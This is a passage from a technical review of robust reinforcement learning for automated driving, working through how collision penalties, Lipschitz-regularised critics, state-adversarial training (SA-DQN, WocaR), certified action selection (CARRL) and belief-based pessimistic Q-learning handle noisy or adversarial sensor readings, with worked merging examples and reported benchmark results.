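Suppose a merge is safe only if the gap is at least 8 m. A safe merge scores 1 point more than staying in lane, and an unsafe one scores $C$ points less. At a reading of 10 m, merging gains 0.91 − 0.09$C$ points on average, so the car should merge if $C$ is below about 10. The table gives the shortest reported gap at which the car should merge, for one reading and for the average of four independent readings of an unchanged gap.

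| Cost of an unsafe merge | One reading (m) | Average of four readings (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 18.6 | 14.0 |

The rows differ only in the collision penalty. With a penalty of 5, the policy merges even when the reading is slightly below the 8 m it needs. With a penalty of 500, it waits for a reading more than twice that distance. The collision penalty therefore determines how cautious a policy becomes when trained on noisy observations, and a designer who chose that penalty for a simulator with perfect sensors may be surprised by the result.

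Memory reduces the uncertainty itself. With a penalty of 50, four readings let the car accept gaps as small as 11.9 m instead of 14.0 m at the same risk. This is consistent with AUTO, which benefited from past observations in rain. Like the Kalman filter, memory doesn't help against persistent errors. If all four readings share the same error, a policy trained on independent errors will underestimate the risk. At an average reading of 11.9 m, it estimates a 2% chance of an unsafe merge, when the true chance is 4.6%.

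The average also depends on the traffic in which the policy trained. If gaps averaged 15 m instead of 30 m, a reading of 10 m would mean a 25% chance that the true gap was under 8 m. A policy trained where gaps averaged 30 m would still act as though the chance were 9%.

Such averaging appears in the experiments of Grabowsky and colleagues, who deleted vehicles from an agent's view. Two vehicles always started ahead of the car, so an empty view nearly always meant that perception had failed. When all the other vehicles vanished from view, the agent trained with deletions braked 95% of the time and used up almost the whole time limit, while the agent trained with accurate perception braked 17% of the time. The first agent would presumably have crawled along a road that really was empty, too.

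In tests that mixed all the kinds of deletion with accurate views, training on deletions raised the share of braking from 22% to 70% and the average distance to the vehicle ahead from 23 to 38 m. The agent trained on deletions finished 58% of its drives, and the agent trained without them finished none. But with accurate perception, training on deletions lowered the completion rate from 85% to 70%. The agent received only the current image, and each kind of deletion lasted between 50 and 400 steps, so a memory might have helped it account for a vehicle that had been there a moment earlier.

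A third agent also received a signal identifying which vehicles were missing. It braked less than the uninformed agent (57%), followed more closely (29 m) and drove faster, which Grabowsky and colleagues interpret as adapting to the situation. But it finished only 33% of the mixed drives, compared with 58% for the uninformed agent. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in the 60 test drives, but it could reflect luck in training, because the researchers compared only one selected policy per set-up.

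### Penalising steepness directly

If small noise acts as a penalty on the gradient, training can use that penalty directly instead of adding noise. The aim is a small Lipschitz constant $L$, where the values of two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $L\delta$. An error of size $\delta$ can then lower the best action's value by at most $L\delta$ and raise another's by the same amount, so the best action stays on top if it leads by more than $2L\delta$. For a lead of 0.5 points and an error of 3 m, $L$ would have to be below 0.083 points per metre. With a critic that flat, the values of pulling out into a 42 m gap and a 10 m gap would differ by less than 2.7 points. Flattening the values also shrinks the lead, so the condition may be no easier to meet.

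Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, penalise only the critic and leave the actor alone. Their critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s) - \bar R\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_s V(s)\|_1^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the return estimated from the next few steps. They combine this with a pessimistic estimate of what comes next. Around each next state, the program searches a small neighbourhood for the state with the lowest value and uses that value when judging the action. On a jagged critic, the lowest point nearby may be an artefact, and the penalty is there to prevent this.

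In a 2024 version of the work, they proved that the best achievable Q-function is itself smooth under certain conditions. If $L_R$ and $L_T$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and of one step of the dynamics, and $\gamma L_T < 1$, then

$$L_{Q^*} \le \frac{L_R}{1 - \gamma L_T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_T = 1$, the true values can be up to ten times as steep as the reward. If $L_T$ exceeds 1.11, so that neighbouring states can drift apart by more than 11% per step, the theorem no longer applies. In a collision, a difference of a few centimetres can lead to very different outcomes. The 2026 version applies the penalty only locally, around states the agent visits, because sudden impacts break the assumption. For driving, the penalty is therefore hardest to justify around collisions, where the values matter most.

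The 2024 version added the method to SAC and tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks in 121 environments with altered masses and friction. Its robustness score is the average of six values, each the worst average reward within a set distance from the normal settings. SC-SAC, an earlier method, also trains on a worst-case next state.

| Task | SAC | SC-SAC | With Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
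| Hopper | 1,266 | 1,426 | 1,943 |
| Walker2d | 2,924 | 2,781 | 3,649 |
| Ant | 3,308 | 3,485 | 3,602 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,619 | 6,809 | 6,041 |

On the hopper, the new method also scored highest under normal settings, so robustness did not visibly reduce its performance there. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), it sometimes did no better than SC-SAC. But each score comes from four training runs, and only the method's advantage over SAC on the hopper was significant at the 5% level. The 2026 version switched to PPO and added a real four-legged robot, for which Chen and colleagues report better performance and smoother actions. The simulated tests changed the physics but left the observations exact, so the idea that a smoother critic helps a car with a bad range reading remains an inference from the inequality above.

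### Better noise than random noise?

Random noise changes the observation in every direction, including the many that don't affect the decision. In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning With Noise Compensation by Autoencoder*, a study from Kyoto University and Honda, Ohashi, Nakanishi and colleagues (2021) instead used noise meant to push the policy towards its worst action. Their network has one shared encoder, which compresses the camera image, and three decoders. The first estimates Q-values in the usual way. The second estimates the value if the agent takes the worst next action, using the target $r + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the program computes the noise from this estimate. The third reconstructs the clean image from the noisy one, which trains the encoder to ignore the noise. The Q-values are trained on clean images to keep the noise out of the target.

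On seven Atari games, the full method withstood random and adversarial noise better than DQN. A version that kept the autoencoder but used plain random noise was not significantly more robust than DQN, even though its noise was ten times as strong.

The driving test used a simple simulator in which the car could steer 9 degrees left or right, or go straight, and had to avoid bright pedestrians for up to 500 steps. Ohashi and colleagues trained each method five times. The full method and a simpler one, whose noise targeted the currently preferred action, both lasted longer than DQN with random noise, adversarial noise and clean images. The two performed about equally well under random noise, and the full method did slightly better under adversarial noise.

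Ohashi and colleagues left the plain-random-noise version out of the driving test, so it is unclear how much the choice of noise contributed in traffic and how much the autoencoder did. The noise also changed pixels, which is quite different from a detector reporting a car 3 m too far back. An encoder trained to remove noise might also remove small objects that matter, so they tested this in the game Breakout by erasing the ball from the image. The Q-values dropped sharply, so the encoder had been preserving the ball.

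Another option is to keep natural noise but give more weight to the kind the learner copes with worst. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated boat that had to reach a goal past six obstacles and four whirlpools. Each episode had one noise pattern, and the program sorted the replay buffer into $J$ groups accordingly. It then minimised the highest of the groups' average losses:

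$$\min_\theta\; \max\big\{\bar\ell_1(\theta),\, \dots,\, \bar\ell_J(\theta)\big\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\bar\ell_j$ is the average loss over the experiences in group $j$. In practice, the update blends the gradients of all the groups and applies the blend only to the network's last layer. When the researchers applied it to every layer, the success rate at the highest noise level fell from 42% to 22%.

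The "worst" group is the one whose returns the critic predicts least accurately, which may not be the one in which the boat crashes most. If the critic accurately predicts the returns of a group with frequent crashes, that group gets little extra weight.

The gains were modest. At the highest noise level, the boat reached its goal in 42% of tests with the new method and 37% with IQN, the distributional learner on which the method builds. At the lowest level, the figures were 63% and 61%. The paper's headline figure is a 12% reduction in collisions, but this compares the new method choosing actions risk-aversely (a 50% collision rate) with IQN choosing them greedily (57%). When both chose greedily, the collision rates were 55% and 57%. When both chose risk-aversely, the rates were 50% and 60%, but the new method reached the goal no more often than IQN and ran out of time more often.

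IQN crashed more often with its risk-averse policy than with its greedy one at all three noise levels. The risk-averse policy used CVaR and became more cautious near obstacles, but it estimated their distance from the same noisy sensors, so it could be cautious at the wrong moments.

### Errors from real perception

Few policies appear to be trained on errors from a model fitted to a real detector. Hanselmann and colleagues built such a model to test a planner. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) still learned from perfect observations, and the paper lists occlusions and detection noise among the things that training must include before the policies can drive in Tartu, Estonia.

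Matching a detector's overall error rate is unlikely to make random noise realistic. In *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025), dropping vehicles at random matched a lidar detector's overall precision. But when the researchers reconstructed vehicles' paths from the remaining detections, the position errors differed significantly from those with real lidar detection, because the random misses occurred in different places from the detector's.

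In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran an actual perception pipeline during training instead of modelling its errors. They took three SAC policies that had learned in CARLA from an exact overhead map and trained them further on a map reconstructed from one front camera. The new map reached only about 20 m ahead, and the vehicles on it hardly overlapped with their true positions. The policies differed only in their rewards. The one with a hand-designed reward for smooth driving slowed from 17.5 to 14.7 km/h, while the two whose rewards came partly from vision-language models sped up from 11.6 to 18.2 km/h and from 9.2 to 11.9 km/h. There was only one training run per policy, but these results agree with the merging example, in which the reward determined how the policy responded to the same sensor.

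The slower policy's collision rate per episode also halved, from 0.65 to 0.33, but its episodes became half as long and its collisions per kilometre rose from 16.3 to 25.7. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the apparent safety gain to the shorter drives.

A policy trained only on exact maps completed 20% of the test routes when given the camera-based map, compared with 27% for the adapted version, a difference of about two drives in 30. The adapted version averaged more collisions per route (0.30 versus 0.20) and controlled the car through a different interface, so the comparison is weak evidence that the extra training helped.

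*DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains two policies. A teacher learns by PPO from the true positions of everything around it, and a camera-only student learns to reproduce the teacher's trajectories. Because the student trains on camera images, its training already includes its own vision network's errors, so nobody has to model them.

However, when a student copies a teacher that has access to the true state, the collision penalty can stop affecting the student's decision. In the merging example, a reading of 10 m meant a 91% chance that the gap was long enough. The teacher would merge in that 91% of cases, so a student that copies its most common response always merges at that reading, whether the crash penalty is 5 points or 500. DriveZero's student proposes several trajectories, and a separate part of the network ranks them by a predicted driving-quality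 score. That ranking can reflect the severity of a crash if the score penalises crashes heavily enough.

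## How is a Q-function trained for the worst sensing error?

Training on random noise weights sensing errors by how often they occur, so a rare error has little effect on the policy, even if it makes the car pull out in front of fast traffic. The alternative is to set a perturbation budget and train for the most harmful error within it.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues, who defined the SA-MDP, add one element to an ordinary MDP: for every true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of readings that an adversary may report. In the lane-change example, $B(s)$ could contain all gaps within 3 m and all speeds within 2 m/s of the truth. The adversary picks a reading $\hat s$ from the set, the policy $\pi$ acts on that reading, and the traffic moves on from the true state. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

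$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

For instance, given the earlier false report of 45 m and 32 m/s, a policy with a four-second time-to-collision threshold pulls out. In the true state, pulling out has a value of 2.1, compared with 5.4 for staying behind the truck.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP problem, in which the adversary's actions are the sensor readings and its reward is the negative of the car's. Applying the equation repeatedly therefore converges to the policy's worst-case value. Finding the best policy is harder, because every change to the policy can change which reading does the most harm.

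Zhang and colleagues show how much harder with an example of three states in a ring. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving on from $S_1$ earns 1 point, staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$ earns 1 point, and everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. (Some of the printed transitions for $S_2$ and $S_3$ contradict the printed rewards and values, which the version here follows.)

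| Policy | Worst-case value in $S_1$ | In $S_2$ | In $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for accurate readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With accurate readings, the best policy moves on from $S_1$ and then stays put, which is worth 100 in every state. The adversary reduces this to zero by reporting $S_1$ as $S_2$ and the other two states as $S_1$, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The adversary can also reduce any other deterministic policy that uses both actions to zero. A policy that chooses by coin toss ignores the reading, so no false report can hurt it, and no deterministic policy does at least as well in all three states.

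The coin toss is not the best policy everywhere either, because always staying earns twice as much in $S_2$ and $S_3$. To match those values of 100, a policy must always stay when the agent is in $S_2$ or $S_3$. To earn anything in $S_1$, it must sometimes move on from there, but then the adversary can report $S_1$ when the agent is in $S_2$, and the agent will sometimes leave $S_2$ too. No policy is best in every state, so a designer has to decide which states matter more.

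The example relies on a budget so large that the reading carries no information, whereas a gap reading accurate to within 3 m still carries a lot. The result still matters for Q-learning because a greedy Q-policy is always deterministic and so cannot represent the coin toss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one remedy may be a policy that uses the history of readings.

### A bound on the lost value

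Zhang and colleagues also prove that the adversary can do only limited damage to a policy whose action probabilities barely depend on the error:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \;\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the policy's value with accurate readings, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant in front of $D$ is $2(1 + 90)R_{\max} = 182R_{\max}$.

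At this discount factor, all values lie between −10 and 10 times the largest reward, so no policy can lose more than 20 times that reward. The bound exceeds this maximum loss once $D$ passes 20/182, or about 0.11, and then gives no information. This is already the case for a policy whose probability of merging could rise from 50% to 62%. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound stops being useful once $D$ passes about 0.01.

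A sensing error either changes a greedy Q-policy's action or leaves it the same, so $D$ is 0 or 1. If gaps and speeds vary continuously, any policy that merges in some states and stays in others has a boundary where even a tiny error changes the action, so the largest $D$ over all states is 1. For a greedy driving policy, the theorem therefore gives a reason to keep the action stable where possible, but no guarantee about the reward.

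### A penalty for changing the action

SA-DQN, the version of deep Q-learning that Zhang and colleagues derived from this result, keeps the usual loss and adds the following penalty, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{s} \max\left\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\; \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*(s))\big],\; -c\right\}$$

The sum covers the states in a training batch, and $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest Q-value at the true state. The expression in square brackets is the amount by which another action's Q-value exceeds that of $a^*(s)$ at the reading $\hat s$. The two inner maxima select the reading and the action for which this difference is largest. The constant $c$ is a small safety margin. Once the Q-value of $a^*(s)$ is higher than every other action's by at least $c$ at every permitted reading, the penalty is constant and no longer affects training.

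At the 42 m gap, $a^*$ is to stay. If the network values pulling out at 5.9 and staying at 5.4 for a reading of 45 m and 32 m/s, the largest lead over staying is 0.5. Training then lowers the value of pulling out and raises the value of staying until the car would stay at that reading too.

Finding the worst reading takes the most computation. One method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how to change the inputs to increase the rival's lead, takes a small step in that direction, moves the reading back into $B(s)$ if it has left, and repeats. This search can miss the worst reading, so the penalty may be too small.

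The other solution bounds the network's output over all permitted readings at once. Each unit in a typical network outputs the larger of 0 and some number $z$. If $z$ can range from −1 to 3 within the budget, the output always lies between the straight lines $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. Replacing every unit with such lines, a method called convex relaxation, gives an upper limit on the rival's lead. This limit may be higher than the largest lead actually possible, but never lower. If it is below zero for every rival, no permitted error can change the action, and the state is certified. In the 2020 experiments, training took about 15 hours for plain DQN, 40 with the search and 50 with the bounds.

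The penalty demands consistency, which is different from safety. Suppose the buffer contains only two true states: the 42 m gap, where staying is better by 3.3 points, and a gap of 45 m with the other vehicle at 32 m/s, where pulling out is better by 0.5. Each lies within the other's budget, so the penalty can only disappear if the car does the same thing in both. Let the second state be $r$ times as common as the first, and let the network adjust the values in each state freely. With a squared-error loss, the penalty then shrinks the 3.3-point margin by $\kappa r$ and the 0.5-point margin by $\kappa / r$. As the designer raises $\kappa$, the margin at 42 m gives way first if

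$$\frac{3.3}{r} < 0.5\,r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r > \sqrt{6.6} \approx 2.6.$$

The car learns to stay in both states when they are equally common, but to pull out in both when the safer gap is three times as common, even if it reads the dangerous gap accurately. A real network shares its parameters between states, so the numbers would differ.

### Early results, and a simpler idea that failed

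The 2020 experiments used Atari games and allowed each pixel to change by at most one brightness step out of 255. Each cell gives the average score with clean images, followed by the score under a ten-step gradient attack.

| Game | Plain DQN | DQN trained on attacked images | SA-DQN, search | SA-DQN, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
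| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

In Pong, the attack reduced the undefended agent's score from perfect to the worst possible, while SA-DQN lost no points. In Freeway, the SA-DQN version trained with bounds scored four points lower on clean images but lost none under attack. The bounds certified every action in Pong and Freeway and 98% in BankHeist, but only 48% in RoadRunner.

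The second column of scores shows an obvious alternative, which is to train ordinary DQN with half of the images under attack. This made the agents worse on clean images and did not protect them from attacks. PPO did even worse on a simulated hopping robot, where its clean score fell from 3,168 to 174 when half of the training steps were under attack, and to 6 when all of them were.

Zhang and colleagues put this failure down to unstable training and to the differences between RL and image classification, where training on attacked images had worked. A more specific reason is that an attack targets the network as it is at that moment, so attacked images in a replay buffer soon become out of date. The attack on the hopper was also weak, because it searched for readings with a low estimated value, which don't always lead to bad actions. For example, reporting a gap as shorter than it is lowers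 the estimated value but only makes the car stay in its lane.

Training against a stronger attack helps. *ATLA*, a later method, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker that learns by RL. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, tested it on the hopper against the strongest attack available to them. ATLA scored 1,232, compared with 856 for the PPO version of the SA penalty and 160 for plain PPO. However, the attacker needs its own training experience, which roughly doubles the amount of training.

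### Worst-case values without an attacker

Liang and colleagues object that keeping a policy's actions stable under attack is not enough. In their example, one of two routes home passes close to a bomb. An attack may change the actions of a policy on either route equally little, but a slight deviation is fatal only near the bomb. A policy should therefore also avoid situations in which a wrong sensor reading would be harmful.

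Their method, WocaR, trains an extra critic that estimates the policy's value under the worst attack. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a'),$$

where $\underline{Q}$ is the worst-case critic and $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted reading of $s'$ would make the current policy take. For a deterministic policy, this is the SA-MDP equation written for Q-values, and Liang and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the policy's true worst-case value. The program finds the set with the same kind of network bounds as SA-DQN. These may include actions the adversary can't really trigger, which makes the estimate too low and never too high.

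Suppose the car earns 0.5 points and arrives in the state with the 42 m gap, where the two actions have values 5.4 and 2.1. Under the four-second policy, a false reading can trigger either action, so the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.39. If the policy has learned to stay at every reading within the budget, staying is the only action in the set, and the target returns to 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.36. The critic thus lowers the value of a situation only while the policy remains vulnerable in it. It learns from experiences already in the buffer and doesn't require training an attacker.

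The DQN version has three networks. One learns ordinary values, one is the worst-case critic, and a third chooses the car's actions. The third learns from a mixture of the other two:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[(1-w)\,Q(s',a') + w\,\underline{Q}(s',a')\big]$$

The weight $w$ stays at zero for the first third of training and then rises to 0.5. (The printed algorithm swaps the weights, which contradicts the described schedule.) WocaR also keeps the SA-DQN penalty but multiplies it in each state by the difference between the best and worst Q-values, so that the penalty matters most where a wrong action does the most harm. In the two-state example, the weight would be 3.3 for the dangerous gap and 0.5 for the safer one. The safer gap would then have to be 6.6 times as common, instead of 2.6 times, before the car learned to pull out in both.

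The Atari tests used a budget of three brightness steps. Against a learned attacker in BankHeist, WocaR scored 754, SA-DQN 489 and plain DQN 102. In Pong, WocaR scored 19.7 and SA-DQN 18.7, which is too close to separate them. SA-DQN had scored 1,176 in BankHeist under the gradient attack, so a robustness score means little unless the strength of the attack is also known.

WocaR trained in about 18 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. On the simulated "half-cheetah" robot, the PPO version of WocaR scored 6,032 without an attack, lower than plain PPO's 7,117. Under the strongest attack, it scored 4,269 and plain PPO scored −356.

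### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Worst-case reasoning can also wait until the car is driving. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a DQN on accurate observations and leave the network alone afterwards. They change only the rule for choosing an action. Since the true state must lie within the budget around the reading $o$, their method, CARRL, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over all those states and picks the action with the highest bound:

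$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{low}}(o, a), \qquad Q_{\text{low}}(o,a) \le \min_{s \in B(o)} Q(s,a)$$

The linear bounds make this fast because their lowest values can be computed without a search. If each input $i$ can be off by up to $\epsilon_i$, and the bound has slope $A_i$ in that input, the lowest value is the bound's value at the sensor reading minus $\sum_i |A_i|\,\epsilon_i$.

Suppose the sensors report a gap of 45 m and a speed of 32 m/s for the other vehicle, and that pulling out is then worth 5.9 points. This value rises by 0.6 points per metre of gap and falls by 1.0 point per m/s of the other vehicle's speed, while staying is always worth 5.4. If the readings can be wrong by up to 3 m and 2 m/s, the guaranteed value of pulling out is 5.9 − 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 1.0 = 2.1, so the car stays. At a reported speed of 32 m/s, an ordinary greedy policy would pull out at reported gaps above 44.2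 m, whereas CARRL would wait for more than 50.5 m. The 6.3 m difference is about twice the range error because the speed error can lower the value by about as much as the range error can.

CARRL also gives a certified limit on how much value its choice could lose. The best case for pulling out is 5.9 + 3.8 = 9.7, so by staying the car loses at most 9.7 − 5.4 = 4.3 points. But this limit is calculated from the network's own Q-values, which may be wrong. If the critic's values for merging are three points too high everywhere, so is the guaranteed value. The Q-values also assume accurate readings from the next step onwards, whereas WocaR's critic allows for errors at every future step.

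For Gaussian sensor noise, which has no upper limit, Everett and colleagues suggest setting each $\epsilon_i$ to two standard deviations, so that the true value of any one input lies within its budget 95% of the time. If the errors in gap and speed are independent, both stay within budget in about 91% of readings, and the chance that both do so in ten independent readings in a row is about 39%. No budget of this kind covers a vehicle that the sensors miss.

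The closest test to driving was a robot that had to avoid another moving agent. The robot travelled at 1 m/s and chose among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The other agent stood still, ignored the robot, or followed one of several avoidance strategies. CARRL recovered much of the performance that the ordinary DQN lost to random and adversarial errors. Its Q-values also reflect how the other agent is likely to respond, so it does more than add a safety distance around the obstacle. Designers can make the robot more or less cautious by assuming a larger or smaller error than the real one.

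### Using earlier readings

CARRL considers every state within the budget around the latest reading, including many that earlier readings rule out. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, excludes the ruled-out states. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes the method and tests which of its components provides the robustness.

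The agent maintains a belief $M$, which here means the set of true states compatible with everything it has observed and done. After each reading it discards the states in $M$ that lie outside the budget. After each action it replaces every remaining state by the states that could follow. It then chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \min_{m \in M \cap B(o)} Q(m, a).$$

Suppose the car's detector reads a gap of 45 m, and the gap is known to be closing at 8 to 12 m/s. From this reading alone, the true gap could be anywhere from 42 to 48 m. If the reading half a second earlier was 54 m, the gap was then at least 51 m and has since shrunk by at most 6 m, so it is now at least 45 m, which rules out the more dangerous half of the range. But if the detector consistently overstates the gap by 3 m, and the true gap has shrunk from 48 to 42 m, the readings are 51 and 45 m. The whole range from 42 to 48 m then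 remains possible, so memory again doesn't help against a persistent error.

Sun and Zheng use the same worst-case rule inside the learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M' \cap B(s')} Q(m, a')$$

Here $M'$ is the belief after the step. These updates are not guaranteed to converge, because the convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning does not apply to them. In Sun and Zheng's tests, as reported by Venkatesh and colleagues, the deep version scored 19.9 out of a possible 21 on clean Pong images. On clean Freeway images it scored 28.8, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent. In a maze, the full method scored 176 under attack, while a version without the belief scored −71.

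### Is the robustness in the values or in the choice?

Sun and Zheng's method is pessimistic in both learning and acting, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. If pessimistic learning were enough, a car could do the heavy computation during training and then take the action with the highest value when driving. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore built a variant, PB-GT, that collects experience under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from the ordinary greedy target. They tested the values from each kind of training with both the worst-case rule and the greedy rule for choosing actions.

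The main test used a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for stepping on the bomb. The adversary may report the agent's cell or a neighbouring one. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so an agent trapped in a loop scores about −1,000. The experiment included 500 repeats of training and 21 trained attackers. In the table, "own attackers" is the average score against three attackers trained for that way of acting, and "worst case" is each run's lowest score with any of the attackers or with no attacker.

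| Values learned by | Action chosen by | No attack | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Highest value | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case rule | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic target | Highest value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic target | Worst-case rule | −687 | −435 | −744 |

With greedy action choice, PB-GT did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning, so collecting data under attack again helped little by itself. Pessimistic values with greedy choice did no better. Replacing greedy choice with the worst-case rule improved the worst case in 90% of runs with pessimistic values and in 76% of runs with PB-GT. When both agents used the worst-case rule, the pessimistic target was better in 65% of runs. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from how the agent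 chooses actions.

The averages in this grid support that conclusion less clearly. The worst-case rule raises greedy PB-GT's worst-case score by 102 points, and the pessimistic target then adds another 104. Against each agent's own attackers, the rule alone lowers PB-GT's score by 47 points and only combining it with the pessimistic target brings a large gain, so the two components seem to work together here.

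The bigger problem is how the full method performs without an attack. With accurate readings, it averaged −687, which is worse than the undefended agent did against its own attackers. About 70% of these episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. The values were mostly sound, since the same agent typically reached the gold when it acted greedily. But the belief still contained three or four cells on average, and near the bomb the worst of them made every useful move look dangerous. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a budget of one cell is too large for such a small grid, but they have not tested this.

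The results were clearer in a continuous version of the grid, where the agent moved in steps of 0.5 and the error in each coordinate was at most 0.25. Under an attack that searched for the most harmful reading, the worst-case rule raised the average score from −15.4 to 0.8 for pessimistic values and from −17.0 to 1.9 for PB-GT. The pessimistic target added no measurable improvement, though this comparison had only five training runs. Without an attack, the worst-case rule lowered the score only slightly. Across ten runs, a version that used the rule without memory did worse under attack than ordinary Q-learning (−26.0 against −20.8), so considering too many possible states can be worse than ignoring the sensing error.

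CartPole, where a moving cart must balance a pole for 500 steps, is the most relevant test for perception noise because it included random errors. Venkatesh and colleagues took networks that had never trained under attack and changed only how they chose actions. Under uniform random noise, the pole stayed up for an average of 291 steps with greedy choice and for all 500 in each of five runs with the worst-case rule. Under the most harmful of nine constant sensor errors, the average was 179 steps with greedy choice and 429 with the worst-case rule. When the constant error was twice as large, the pole stayed up for 11 steps with greedy choice and 140 with the worst-case rule, in two runs. Pessimistic fine-tuning did not improve on the original network, lasting 484 steps under random noise compared with 500 for the original network using the worst-case rule.

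These results are evidence against training pessimistically and then acting greedily, but not against every kind of robust training. The pessimistic target changes what the agent expects of the future, but the value stored for a 45 m gap is still the value of a true 45 m gap. An agent that acts greedily on a false reading of 45 m therefore still uses the wrong value. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test SA-DQN or WocaR, which directly train the action that the network takes at a false reading.

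In the continuous grid and CartPole, the program computed its belief from the exact equations of motion, so the set of possible states always contained the true one. A car could not do this in traffic because no exact equations describe what other drivers will decide. When the researchers replaced the exact belief in CartPole with one learned by a recurrent network, the agent lasted only 132 steps with accurate readings and 11 against an attacker.

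The worst-case rule took 1.14 milliseconds per decision in CartPole, which is 34 times as long as greedy choice but still short for a car that decides ten times a second. However, each added input doubles the number of combinations to check. The program checked two values for each of CartPole's four inputs, which makes 16 combinations. With six surrounding vehicles and four numbers for each, it would have to check $2^{24}$, or almost 17 million. CARRL avoids this search by using a formula to compute bounds, although looser bounds would make the car wait for larger gaps.

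## Does robust training distort the values it learns?

SA-DQN's penalty acts on the difference between two Q-values, and training can widen that difference without making either value more accurate. In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that robust training does this, causing the network to overestimate the best action's value and rank the remaining actions in the wrong order.

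### How the penalty moves the values

Take the state in which pulling out is worth 5.9 and staying behind the truck 5.4, and add a third action, braking, worth 5.0. While the penalty is active, it equals $\kappa$ times the strongest rival's value minus the best action's value, both at the worst permitted reading. Its slope is $-\kappa$ for the best action, $+\kappa$ for the strongest rival and zero for every other action. If the values at that reading move together with those at the true state, the squared error $(Q-y)^2$ balances the penalty where

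$$Q_{\text{best}} = y_{\text{best}} + \frac{\kappa}{2}, \qquad Q_{\text{rival}} = y_{\text{rival}} - \frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.8$, the learned value of pulling out rises to 6.3 and that of staying falls to 5.0, the same as braking. Pulling out's lead over the second-best action has grown from 0.5 to 1.3, and the network no longer distinguishes the second-best action from the third.

The inflated best value also enters the targets. If the penalty is active in every state, the excess $b$ settles at the solution of $b = \gamma b + \kappa/2$, which is 4 points for $\gamma = 0.9$. Unlike maximisation bias, this excess would arise even if the estimates had no random errors. Most of it is harmless because the other actions' targets also rise by 3.6 points, so the ranking doesn't change.

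If every value could move freely, the second and third actions could tie but not swap places. They can swap when states share parameters, as in Korkmaz's example with two states and three actions. Action A is best in state 1, B is best in state 2, and C is second-best in both. Each action has one set of weights, which the network uses in both states. The numbers below satisfy Korkmaz's conditions, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a perturbation budget of 0.1. The distorted values come from raising the weights of A and B by 10% and lowering C's by 10%.

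| Action in state 1 | True value | Distorted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.495 |

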